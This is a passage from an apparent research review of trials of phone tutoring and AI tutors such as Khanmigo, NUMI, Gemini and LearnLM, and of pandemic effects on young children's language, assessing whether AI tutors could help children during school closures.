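Families' motivation is harder to rule out. The Botswana trial enrolled only parents who wanted the help, while those in Sierra Leone and Kenya tried to reach every child in the chosen schools and grades. Crawfurd and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the calls failed for parents of all backgrounds and because the families who signed up in Botswana resembled the wider population. But two parents with the same schooling can differ greatly in motivation. If motivation did matter, a government that gave every child an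 AI tutor in an emergency should expect smaller gains than those found in a trial with volunteers.

Targeting and extra study at home are the most plausible explanations, and the Bangladeshi programme had both.

### Practice software and the pupils who kept using it

Practice software records cover only the children who logged in, and a closure changes which children do. This limits the evidence from the software, including the two early studies of maths software that found gains. The records still appear to offer better evidence than phone trials because they include every answer from thousands of children before and during a closure.

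A maths program's average score can rise during a school closure even if every pupil gets worse, because weak pupils may stop logging in. Suppose that 100 pupils use the program at school. Half are strong and get 70 per cent of the problems right, and the other half are weak and get 50 per cent right, so the average is 60 per cent. When the school closes, every pupil's score falls by 2 percentage points and 25 of the weak pupils stop logging in. The 50 strong pupils now score 68 per cent and the 25 remaining weak pupils score 48 per cent, so the average rises to 61.3 per cent.

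Researchers can avoid this error by following the same pupils over time. In the example, they would see that the 75 who stayed each lost 2 points. They would still not know how the 25 who left had done, and those pupils had no practice and probably lost more.

The same records can also show a decline. If each active pupil solves ten problems a day and a quarter of the class drops out, daily practice per enrolled pupil falls from 10 problems to 7.5. An analyst could truthfully report either that accuracy rose or that practice fell by 25 per cent. The second figure is more useful for a forecast about AI tutors because it counts the children who dropped out. If most of them come from poor families, a platform can report good average results while the gap between rich and poor pupils widens.

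The phone trials show that this kind of selection can be large. In Sierra Leone, Crawfurd and colleagues reached just under 60 per cent of the children they tried to phone for the final survey. Those they missed were more likely to live outside the capital and to have parents with no schooling. The researchers then searched for the missing children in person, which raised the total to 90 per cent. A software company can't follow up in this way with pupils who have stopped logging in.

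Answers given at home are also harder to interpret, because a parent or older sister may be supplying some of them, and a child with no other lessons may spend far longer on the program than before. Extra practice can produce real learning, but it may also improve the child's performance on that program's type of question more than their maths in general. Rising scores in the software are therefore compatible with the losses that Engzell and colleagues measured in Dutch schools. At best, they show that children who kept practising at home could keep improving at what they practised.

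### What a live person added

The Botswana trial and the five-country trials gave some families texts and others texts with calls, to separate the effect of the material from that of the person. In Botswana, the calls accounted for the whole gain of 0.12 SD. In the five-country trials, they accounted for about 0.24 of the 0.32 SD gain. Besides a human voice, a call brings explanations, extra problems and a fixed time each week when somebody expects the child to have done the work. An AI tutor can supply the explanations and problems, but a child may find the tutor easier to ignore than a person who calls every week.

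A voice without well-matched teaching achieved little. Kenyan teachers' five-minute checks did nothing for maths, and neither did the scripted calls in Sierra Leone.

In Bangladesh, however, recorded lessons worked without a live teacher. In *Delivering Remote Learning Using a Low-tech Solution*, Wang, Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested lessons that families could play by dialling a free number on a basic mobile phone. The trial covered 1,763 primary-school children in 90 villages during 2021. Each of the 60 lessons lasted 16 to 18 minutes. Recorded teachers and pupils talked through an exercise and paused for the child at home to answer, count or clap. After 15 weeks, children who were offered the lessons were 0.60 SD ahead in reading and maths. Weaker pupils and those whose caregivers had little schooling gained the most.

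The gain from the recorded lessons was about the same as Hassan and colleagues found with live volunteers in the same country. An hour with a volunteer may still have taught more than an hour of recordings, since the complete set of recordings lasted about 17 hours, against 6.5 hours of calls. The gains are harder to compare because the two trials used different tests in different years, and some schools reopened part-time before the recorded lessons ended.

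A caregiver, usually the mother, sat with the child through the recorded lessons, drew figures and checked that the child did the activities. Field staff had visited each home beforehand with a guidebook. Wang and colleagues say that they cannot separate the caregiver's effect from that of the lessons. More than 70 per cent of the children completed at least two-thirds of the course, which is unlikely to have happened if they had only been given a phone number. The trial does show that an adult with about seven years of schooling can make automated lessons work, even if she could not teach the subject herself.

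Text messages can also help when they prompt people to use teaching that is already available. In Brazil, messages to caregivers improved pupils' learning during remote schooling, according to *Neglecting students' socio-emotional skills magnified learning losses during the pandemic*. The messages encouraged families rather than teaching maths, and the pupils had remote classes to return to.

A live voice seems to have mattered more for how children felt than for what they learned. Wellbeing improved with video tutoring in Italy, and in the five-country trials Angrist and colleagues found that children who got calls enjoyed school more, worried less and were more ambitious. Kenyan pupils who got calls were more likely to believe that their teachers cared about them, though their maths did not improve. The Bangladeshi recordings had no clear effect on empathy, perseverance or behaviour, and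 15 extra lessons on leadership did not improve leadership, communication or planning. The comparison is rough because the trials used different measures, but it suggests that a machine could replace more of the teaching a tutor does than the company a tutor provides.

Live calls were also cheap, at about $11 per child in the five-country trials, $19 in Botswana and $20 in Bangladesh, although the Bangladeshi programme relied on unpaid volunteers who each looked after only two families. The recorded lessons cost $27.50 per child, but about half of that was fixed costs, so the cost per child would fall with more users. In a closure where teachers are still on the payroll and most families have a phone, an AI tutor should therefore be compared with a weekly call from a person. The case for AI is stronger where there are too few people to make the calls, or where children need help more than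 once a week.

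## What AI tutors achieve, with and without an adult present

An AI tutor can match lessons to a child's level, as the better phone programmes did. Whether it can keep a child working is less clear, because most trials of AI tutors took place in schools, with a teacher in the room. A forecast for school closures has to allow for what that teacher contributed.

### How an AI tutor handles a wrong answer

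Khanmigo usually starts by asking pupils to show their working. In one exchange, which Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase in *One Click Away*, a pupil had entered 48 as the area of a triangle. When Khanmigo asked where the number came from, the pupil said it was 6 times 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what came next for a triangle.

NUMI, a maths practice program that researchers built to test AI tutoring, follows a more fixed routine. In both of its versions, pupils watch a short video and then solve problems. After a wrong answer, the version without AI shows a written solution, which the pupil can study or ignore. The version with AI takes the pupil through the solution one step at a time. According to the trial plan in AEA RCT Registry's *NUMI* (2026), the tutor suggests a misunderstanding that could have led to the mistake, then asks a yes-or-no, multiple-choice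 or short-answer question at each step. It works from a stored correct solution instead of solving the problem itself. The pupil then gets a new problem to do alone.

Pupils can also ask for help before they answer. A button marked "Help me get started" offers two possible first steps, one correct and the other based on a common misunderstanding. The tutor explains which is right and sends the pupil back to the problem. The button then disappears until the pupil has tried two more questions.

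Oreopoulos and colleagues tested NUMI in March 2026 with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8, who each used it for one maths lesson. The program randomly assigned each pupil a version with or without an AI tutor. It also required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among pupils under that rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, and they needed about one attempt fewer to get back to a correct answer. But getting there took them nearly three minutes longer, so they covered less material in the lesson.

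A week later, 40.2 per cent of the pupils who had used the AI tutor under the three-in-a-row rule correctly answered a question of the first type they had practised, compared with 37.0 per cent of those who had practised without AI. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). If it is real, it is a useful gain for one lesson, since practice without AI had raised scores on that type of question by only about four points.

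### Tutors that coach and tutors that give answers

Khanmigo and NUMI ask questions instead of giving the answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot will usually solve a problem that a pupil pastes in. The best-known evidence that this difference matters comes from Turkish high schools, where Bastani and colleagues randomly gave pupils no AI, unrestricted access to GPT-4, or a version of GPT-4 that coached them with hints designed by teachers. Pupils with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse than the no-AI group in a later exam taken without AI. The coached pupils avoided this harm but learned no more than the no-AI group. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the coached pupils may have lost interest once they found the tutor would not give them answers.

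GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the problem remains because pupils can copy correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

Later evidence shows that an ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. They scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them.

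Only 9 per cent of the students who used ChatGPT relied on it mainly to do the writing. The students were undergraduates in a supervised room, and their pay depended on how well they did. A 12-year-old with homework to hand in has more reason to copy. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Pupils often find coaching annoying. One Tennessee pupil's message to Khanmigo, lightly altered for anonymity, began "just give me it I already got it wrong". A teacher can see when pupils give up on the coaching. At home, a child can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, and a parent working in the next room is unlikely to notice.

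### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The Khanmigo trial is the longest test of an AI tutor in ordinary schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises matched to each pupil's latest test results. Pupils could open Khanmigo with one click while doing the exercises.

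The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with ordinary remedial teaching and can't isolate the effect of the AI.

Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or 0.06 SD per school year across the two years. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. These figures measure the effect of assignment, so they include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions, about 40 per cent of the total by the last term. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated effect is 0.14 SD. The evidence for a gain is reasonable but not overwhelming, because the result per term narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance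 under a stricter test (p = 0.051).

The gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy without AI. Each hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Eames and colleagues had earlier studied the platform without Khanmigo and found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

Khanmigo may have added so little because pupils did not use it often. In records from 563 pupils in the second year, 96 per cent had sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil used it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When pupils wrote to it after a mistake, they usually sent about three messages.

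Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. About 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, though some of these may have been good replies, since the questions often call for a number. Another 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 per cent were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9 per cent had nothing to do with the exercise, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

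Oreopoulos and Low conclude that AI tutoring is limited by how much pupils use it, since nearly all the pupils in the grades chosen for Khanmigo had access to it. Having a teacher and timetabled sessions got pupils to do about half an hour of exercises a week, but did not get them to talk to the tutor. The typical American Khan Academy user does a few hours of exercises a year.

The trials give strong evidence that access to AI tutors does not lead to use, but much weaker evidence about how much more pupils would have learned if they had used the tutors more. Pupils who chatted with Khanmigo more often did not improve faster than others who mastered the same number of skills. That comparison may understate the tutor's benefit, because pupils probably ask for help when they are struggling. But NUMI started its explanations automatically after mistakes, so pupils received far more tutoring,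 and the gain a week later was still small.

### Pupils who never opened the program

Younger children used an AI tutor even less when they had no one to work with. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI program that teaches reading. One took place in after-school clubs with 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5, and the other during the school day with 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3. More than 80 per cent of the pupils were from poor families. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to use the program either independently or in a small group with a human tutor.

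Every pupil was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among those working independently, 39 per cent in the clubs and 47 per cent in the schools never used the program. Average use, including those who never opened it, was about two minutes a week in the clubs and five in the schools. The program's maker recommends 30 minutes. Pupils who used it tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to have special educational needs.

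The human tutors spent ten minutes asking pupils how they were, kept them working on the program for 15 minutes and ended with a short reflection. They did not teach reading. Pupils with a tutor had half as much planned time on the program as the other pupils, but they used it more, by about one minute a week in the clubs and four in the schools. They also read 71 to 80 per cent more stories. The extra use totalled about 22 minutes per pupil in the clubs and 98 in the schools. Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising after so little extra practice.

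The tutors in the school trial were middle-school pupils with good marks in English. If a 13-year-old can get a seven-year-old to use a reading program more, an older brother or sister might manage it during a closure. But the tutors did not increase the number of pupils who opened the program at all. The school may also have mattered more than the tutor. Pupils without a tutor averaged 18 minutes a week in one of the two schools and three minutes in the other, though the 18-minute average comes from only 13 children.

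Human tutors can also support pupils online. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) compared pupils who had human tutors alongside maths software with pupils who had only the software. Those with tutors used the software more and became more proficient, and weaker pupils may have benefited most, though the study did not assign pupils at random. Robinson and colleagues note that the tutors worked remotely, so a school could keep such a programme going during a closure. The programme cost about $700 per pupil a year, compared with $15 for Khanmigo.

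### Lessons that teachers built around AI

The results were much better in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned their lessons around an AI tutor. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Over eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the classes used Guided Learning, a coaching mode in Google's Gemini chatbot, for about half of their maths lessons.

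The teacher began each of these lessons by explaining its aim. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared device, using opening questions the teacher had written for Gemini. Afterwards the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training alone can't explain the difference in results.

Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, based on the slow progress typical of poorer countries. At the World Bank's figure of 0.33 SD a year, the gain is about nine months of learning. A separate company wrote and ran the tests, which reduces the risk of bias in a trial of Google's own product. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, so about a fifth of those who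 enrolled seem to have missed one of the two tests.

Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours with the tutor, more than the 12 that Google had asked for, and 69 per cent of pupils reached 12 hours. Google compares that 69 per cent with about 5 per cent for voluntary educational technology. The comparison is misleading because the 69 per cent comes from attendance records, and pupils reached 12 hours by attending lessons in which the teacher used Gemini.

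Pupils also seem to have learned to use the tutor better. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25 per cent of queries in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. The technical report puts answer-seeking at 5 per cent over the whole trial, so the two documents must use different measures.

Stronger pupils gained more. A pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.2 SD more than an average pupil, and by the same figures a pupil who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. This pattern is a problem for crisis use because weak pupils lost the most when schools closed. It may not hold for AI tutors in general, since the Khanmigo trial found no sign of it. Teachers in Sierra Leone mentioned that some pupils struggled with reading and with using a device, and either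 difficulty would hold back a pupil who had to type questions to a chatbot.

The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from working in pairs or having a device. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025), in which teachers guided pupils through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. That trial has the same limitation, since some of the benefit could come from the extra hours of English.

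In England, adults had even more control over an AI tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others, Google's LearnLM model drafted each message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw it. The pupils believed they were talking to a person.

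| Type of help | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| AI drafts checked by a human tutor | 93% | 66% |

The AI drafts were at least as good as the human tutors' own messages and clearly better than hints. The five-point lead over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance.

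Human tutors sent 74 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and later found five factual errors in them and nothing harmful. This is encouraging for children who might use such a tutor unsupervised, but they would miss the human tutors' edits. Of these edits, 44 per cent changed the pace, often because a pupil was fed up with being questioned. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave, but kept getting questions from LearnLM about how they got it. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. Without a person checking, some of these pupils would probably have stopped replying.

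### Which trials come closest to a child at home

The table below lists the trials by how much the adults did, from most to least. It includes a trial by Henkel and colleagues (2024), summarised in *One Click Away*, in which pupils from 11 schools in Ghana used a maths tutor on WhatsApp. It also includes a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, by Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. The Nigerian trial belongs next to the one in Sierra Leone.

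| Trial | What adults or older pupils did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi, England | Checked every message | At least as good as human tutors |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Planned and led each lesson | +0.26 SD |
| Reading program with a tutor, US | Sat with a small group and encouraged them | More use, no gain in reading |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Ran a daily remedial session | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
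| WhatsApp tutor, Ghana | Set aside two school sessions a week | +0.36 SD |
| NUMI, Tennessee | Kept the class working, gave no help with maths | +3 points on one question, possibly chance |
| Medly, England | Set a weekly task, in class or as homework | +0.33 SD |
| Reading program without a tutor, US | Provided access and scheduled time | 39 to 47% never used it |

The gains do not shrink steadily as adults do less, partly because the trials used very different tests. Medly pupils gained more from about two planned hours than pupils in Sierra Leone did from 15. The Medly test had only five questions, all on the one topic pupils had been revising, whereas the Khanmigo trial used a national test of general maths. Three in ten pupils in the Medly trial missed the final test, more from the comparison group than from the Medly group. Medly's true effect on pupils' knowledge of science is probably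 well below 0.33 SD.

Having an adult present made a clearer difference to how long children used the tutors. Pupils in Sierra Leone averaged 15 hours in about two months when a teacher led, and pupils in Tennessee averaged about 11 hours in the second school year when a teacher supervised. Children who used the reading program independently averaged less than an hour in total in the clubs and roughly two hours in the schools.

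None of these trials left a child alone at home with an AI tutor. The closest are Medly and the reading program without a human tutor, and their results conflict. Medly pupils were in Years 9 and 10, old enough to study alone, and were revising for exams on material a teacher had already taught them. A teacher also set the task each week. Survey responses on how Medly was used are available for only six of the 39 teacher trials, and two of those set it as homework, so the gain may come mostly from use in lessons. The children using the reading program were much younger and had no exam to prepare for.

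During a school closure, a teenager whose teacher still sets and checks work could probably gain something from an AI tutor, but a seven-year-old using one without an adult beside them would probably gain almost nothing. Harrison and colleagues also compared Medly with revision using other resources, such as BBC Bitesize, so their result is a fair guide to what AI could add for pupils who already have websites and worksheets at home.

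### Would newer tutors be used more?

Pupils had to click on Khanmigo and write something before it would help them. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has accepted that this did not work. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in an interview in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared the tutor to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help, which most never do. One could therefore argue that the disappointing trials tested a passive design, and that a tutor that speaks first, talks aloud and remembers the pupil would do better.

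An AI tutor that starts the conversation probably gets more use if it interrupts the work when a pupil makes a mistake. The Tennessee trial offers a small test of starting the conversation without interrupting. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its chat window opened by itself soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, after mistakes or at any other time. Pupils can easily ignore an open window. NUMI, by contrast, put its explanation between the pupil and the next problem, and 42 per cent of the pupils who had the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule typed at least one substantive message about maths during a single lesson. Eedi's chats also started automatically after a mistake.

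There is less evidence on tutors that talk, and none of the trials above compared one with a text-based tutor. Some companies already sell them. Third Space Learning says in *From Traditional Tutoring to AI Tutoring* that its own tutor, Skye, listens to pupils explain their reasoning and replies aloud. Voice could matter a great deal for children who are too young to type, and for pupils like those in Sierra Leone who struggle to read.

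Memory should help an AI tutor fit its teaching to the pupil, and could also make it better company. Khan Academy now tells Khanmigo which skills a pupil has mastered and prompts it to offer a review of earlier ones when needed, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. One of the Eedi tutors liked to greet pupils she had helped before, but found that LearnLM could not do this because it had no record of past sessions. Khan Academy planned to bring its redesigned tutor to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended, so the trial did not measure how well the new version works.

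These features only work if the child opens the program, so they could help the Tennessee pupils, who were already doing exercises at a screen, more than the young readers who never logged in. A tutor could send reminders to a phone, but in the closure trials text messages on their own did little for test scores. Khan, quoted in an article by the McGraw Prize, now thinks that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems".

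Better evidence should come from a year-long trial of NUMI that began in August 2026, with about 1,800 pupils in grades 4 to 9. Each class uses the program every week. A random half of the pupils get the AI tutor in the first term, and the rest get it in the second. The researchers will also vary the tutor's tone and how it asks for replies, to find out what gets pupils to engage. Pupils who do not finish the weekly exercise in class complete it at home or in spare time during the week, so some will use the tutor without a teacher nearby.

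## Language and social skills up to age eight

Young children learn to talk and to understand other people mostly through exchanges in which someone responds to what they do. When a one-year-old points at a bus and says "buh", her father might look at it and say, "Yes, a big red bus." She hears the word while looking at the bus, and she learns that making a sound gets an answer. Psychologists call their shared focus on the bus joint attention, and *Growing up with Artificial Intelligence* (Xu and He, 2026) describes it as fundamental to early language learning.

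Picture-book reading offers a way to measure how much an adult's replies add to children's language learning. In dialogic reading, an adult asks open questions about the story, repeats the child's good answers and expands incomplete ones. A meta-analysis cited in *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* found that this improved children's general vocabulary by 0.42 SD and the vocabulary they used in speech by 0.59 SD. Children at risk of language problems gained less, possibly because the questions were too hard for them.

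Contact with other people also seems to help children work out what others think. Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan note in *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood* (2024) that preschoolers' skill at this is linked to the amount and quality of their interaction with parents, siblings and other children.

During lockdown, under-fives in England lost most of their daily contacts, but their parents were at home more. A toddler whose parents had time to talk might therefore have developed faster, while one whose parents were busy or unwell might have developed more slowly.

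### Babies and toddlers

Most of the evidence on babies comes from the Ages and Stages Questionnaire, a screening tool that parents usually fill in. Its third edition has 30 questions, six on each of five areas: communication, large movements, fine movements, problem-solving, and personal and social skills. For example, in the communication section, parents of two-year-olds are asked whether their child can name something in a picture, such as a ball, when the parent points to it. "Yes" scores 10 points, "sometimes" 5 and "not yet" 0, so the maximum for each area is 60. A score at least two standard deviations below the average suggests a possible delay and a need for follow-up, but it is not a diagnosis.

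*COVID-19 Pandemic and Infant Neurodevelopmental Impairment* (Hessami, Norooznezhad and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight studies of babies up to a year old. The odds of a low communication score were 1.70 times as high during the pandemic as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.37 to 2.11). If 5 in 100 babies had low scores before the pandemic, about 8 in 100 would have had them during it. The review found no significant difference in the other four areas of development, although at 12 months parents also reported more problems with personal and social skills.

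The eight studies covered 21,419 babies, but the evidence on communication is limited. Two Columbia University researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *Pandemic didn't change infant nerve development, study finds* noted that the comparison over time used only 3,215 pandemic babies and 9,981 earlier ones, and that the questionnaire does not predict long-term outcomes when parents complete it in infancy.

The gap was still there at age two in Ireland, where the CORAL study followed babies born in the first three months of the pandemic. A quarter of them did not meet another child their own age in their first year, according to Neuroscience News' *COVID-Era Infants Show Slight Delay in Communication Skills at Age Two*. At two, 11.9 per cent of the 312 CORAL children scored below the communication cut-off, compared with 5.4 per cent of 605 Irish children born before the pandemic. The two groups had similar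 scores for fine movements, problem-solving, and personal and social skills.

A much larger American study found only small changes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins analysed questionnaires completed between 2018 and 2022 for 50,205 children aged up to five (Lucas, 2024, *Pandemic led to some developmental milestone delays in infants and toddlers*). Communication scores fell by about 3 per cent, and scores for problem-solving and for personal and social skills fell by about 2 per cent. Movement scores did not change. For a child who would otherwise have scored 50 for communication, a 3 per cent drop is 1.5 points, less than the difference between answering "yes" and "sometimes" to a single question.

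The number of low scores can double even when the average drops only slightly. Even in Ireland, the average communication score was only 4.2 points lower in the pandemic group (49.5 against 53.7), but the scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 15.1 instead of 11.6. Most of the CORAL toddlers were talking normally, and a minority had fallen well behind. In a group of 100, six or seven more children than usual scored below the cut-off. An AI program for toddlers in a future lockdown would do the most good if it reached those few children, whom a program that slightly improved the average might miss.

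### Why infection in pregnancy is an unlikely cause

The virus itself could have harmed babies before birth, in which case more conversation might not have helped them. Hessami and colleagues tested this by comparing pandemic babies whose mothers had caught COVID-19 during pregnancy with those whose mothers had not. The exposed babies were no more likely to have communication problems (odds ratio 0.53), but they had higher odds of problems with fine movements.

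This comparison included only 171 exposed babies, so its confidence interval is wide (0.15 to 1.89) and it can't rule out a moderate effect on communication. But infection was too rare to explain the overall rise. In the review, about 8 per cent of the pandemic babies whose mothers' infection status was known had been exposed. Even if exposure nearly doubled their odds of a low score, the share of all babies with low scores would rise only from 5 in 100 to about 5.3, well short of the observed 8. One of the Chinese studies also tested babies who were already 6 or 12 months old in spring 2020, so their mothers had been pregnant before the virus spread.

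The remaining explanation is the conditions in which the babies grew up. Hessami and colleagues suggest that stressed mothers may have responded less to their babies, and that babies missed visits from relatives and time in childcare. They had no data on how isolated each baby was, so they could not test which explanation fit better. Part of the rise may also come from parents judging their children differently, so assessments by other people are valuable.

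Doctors in Kobe, Japan, examine children at age three and talk briefly with each one. *Impact of the COVID‐19 Pandemic on Child Development and Caregiving* (Suemune, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 62,192 children. Doctors found language problems in 2.1 per cent of the children born between April 2014 and March 2017, who were checked before the pandemic, and in 3.6 per cent of those born in the pandemic's first year. Parents reported a rise of similar size for babies, and because doctors also found one, parents' anxiety is less likely to explain the whole effect.

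The share of Kobe parents who said their child could not make a three-word sentence rose from 3.4 to 4.4 per cent, and the share who said their child could not name any playmates rose from 3.9 to 5.5 per cent. The question about playmates may partly measure whether the child had any to name.

### Preschoolers in Japan and California

Older preschoolers may have fallen further behind than toddlers. Sato, Fukai and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Early Childhood Development*, studied nursery children in a suburb of Tokyo. Nursery teachers recorded which of more than 130 behaviours each child could do, and the researchers converted the total into a developmental age in months. Children who turned five during the pandemic were 4.39 months behind those who turned five before it (95 per cent credible interval 1.27 to 7.66). The interval is wide partly because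 the pre-pandemic group had only 91 children.

Three-year-olds showed no such delay. If anything, they were ahead in some areas, including their grasp of language concepts and their relationships with adults and other children. Sato and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds gained from more one-to-one time with their parents, while five-year-olds missed the friends and teachers who matter more at that age. The suburb was well off, so its parents may have been better able than most to make up for what their children were missing.

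The good results for three-year-olds seem to conflict with the language problems that doctors found in Kobe. One likely reason is that the children in the Tokyo suburb had started nursery before the pandemic, whereas the Kobe children with the most language problems had lived under restrictions since birth. The Tokyo children kept attending nursery for most of the pandemic, apart from a two-month closure and reduced attendance during later emergencies. The studies also measured different things, since Sato and colleagues looked at the average child and the Kobe doctors counted children with problems.

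The differences between children in the Tokyo suburb grew, as they did in Ireland, most of all in how the children related to adults. Five-year-olds whose parents showed signs of depression fell a further 2.6 months behind during the pandemic. Three-year-olds were about two months ahead in development for each extra point their nursery scored on a seven-point quality scale.

Scott and colleagues measured one social skill, the understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. They began testing Californian preschoolers in 2019 for another purpose, had to stop in March 2020 and resumed in September 2021. They tested 41 children before the lockdowns and 55 afterwards, all between three and a half and five and a half years old.

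In one test, the experimenter showed the child a crayon box that turned out to contain plasters, then asked what a puppet who had not looked inside would think was in it. Children who understand false beliefs say "crayons". In another test, a toy pig put something in one container and left, and a toy dog moved it to a second container. The child had to say where the pig would look for it.

Children tested after the lockdowns did worse than an earlier group on a task that required thinking about other minds, but only if they came from families with lower incomes and less education. These children even struggled with a simpler version of the task that children in earlier studies had passed at two and a half. Their language scores and self-control were no worse than the earlier group's, so the problem seems specific to that skill. The sample is small, and splitting it by family background leaves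 even fewer children in each group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Scott and colleagues cite research in which toddlers from better-off families learned words faster than expected during lockdown, especially when their parents read with them. Vocabulary grew more slowly in toddlers who had more screen time.

These findings suggest that AI might help two groups of young children during a closure. Toddlers with stressed or overworked parents need somebody to respond to them, and children of about five need playmates. Researchers have tested AI mostly in the parent's role, reading stories with children.

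### AI reading partners

Ying Xu, a developmental researcher now at Harvard, and her colleagues ran the best-known experiments. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), they programmed a smart speaker to read a story to children aged three to six. The speaker paused nine times to ask a question, sorted the child's answer into one of several categories and played a suitable reply. Some of the 90 children read with the speaker and others with an adult. Guided conversation with the speaker helped children understand the story as much as guided conversation with the adult did.

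A second experiment separated the effect of the questions from that of the reading partner. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022) randomly assigned 117 children to hear a story from either a smart speaker or an adult, with or without questions. Questions improved comprehension whether the speaker or the adult read the story, and led children to talk more about the story and less about other things.

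AI provided nearly all the improvement in story comprehension that the adult's questions did. But the adult was a researcher, and a parent could have linked the story to the child's own life, such as last week's trip to the zoo. Every child also had a story read to them, in a session somebody had set up. The second experiment recruited from childcare centres in middle-class areas, and the children most at risk in a lockdown may respond differently.

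Machines can also teach individual words. Xu and He describe an experiment in which preschoolers learned the names of unfamiliar animals equally well from a robot and from a person. In another, a GPT-4 system made up stories with children that included mathematical terms, and the children learned about as much as with a human partner.

How expressively a robot speaks may affect how well children learn words from it. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a robot told children a story and asked 11 questions during it. Children who answered more questions recognised more of the new words afterwards, but only when the robot spoke with expression. The children chose whether to answer, so those who answered more may already have known more words.

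Whether the machine responds to what the child says also matters. In television shows such as *Dora the Explorer*, a character asks a question, pauses and then gives the same reply whatever the child says. *Analyzing Children's Verbal Engagement with a Conversational Agent* describes science videos, made with the American broadcaster PBS KIDS, in which the character's reply depends on the child's answer. According to Xu and He, children aged three to six learned more science from talking to these characters than from watching passively. In a separate study, children at first talked as readily to a program that gave generic replies as to one that responded to what they said, but over time they increasingly preferred the responsive one.

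All these experiments measured what children learned from particular stories, videos or word lists. Babies and toddlers fell behind in everyday communication during the pandemic, and no experiment of this kind shows that months of talking to a machine would improve it.

### Taking turns in a conversation

In the 2021 experiment, children who read with an adult gave longer answers, used a wider range of words and kept closer to the topic than those who read with a smart speaker. The differences were larger on questions that required them to predict or infer something. Children spoke more clearly to the speaker, perhaps because they doubted it would understand them. In an interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Education, Xu said that children also take the lead more often with a person, asking about what they have just heard and offering their own ideas.

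These differences could matter a great deal if a machine became a toddler's main conversation partner for months. A child who gives short answers to questions gets less practice at building sentences and starting conversations, even if she understands the story perfectly.

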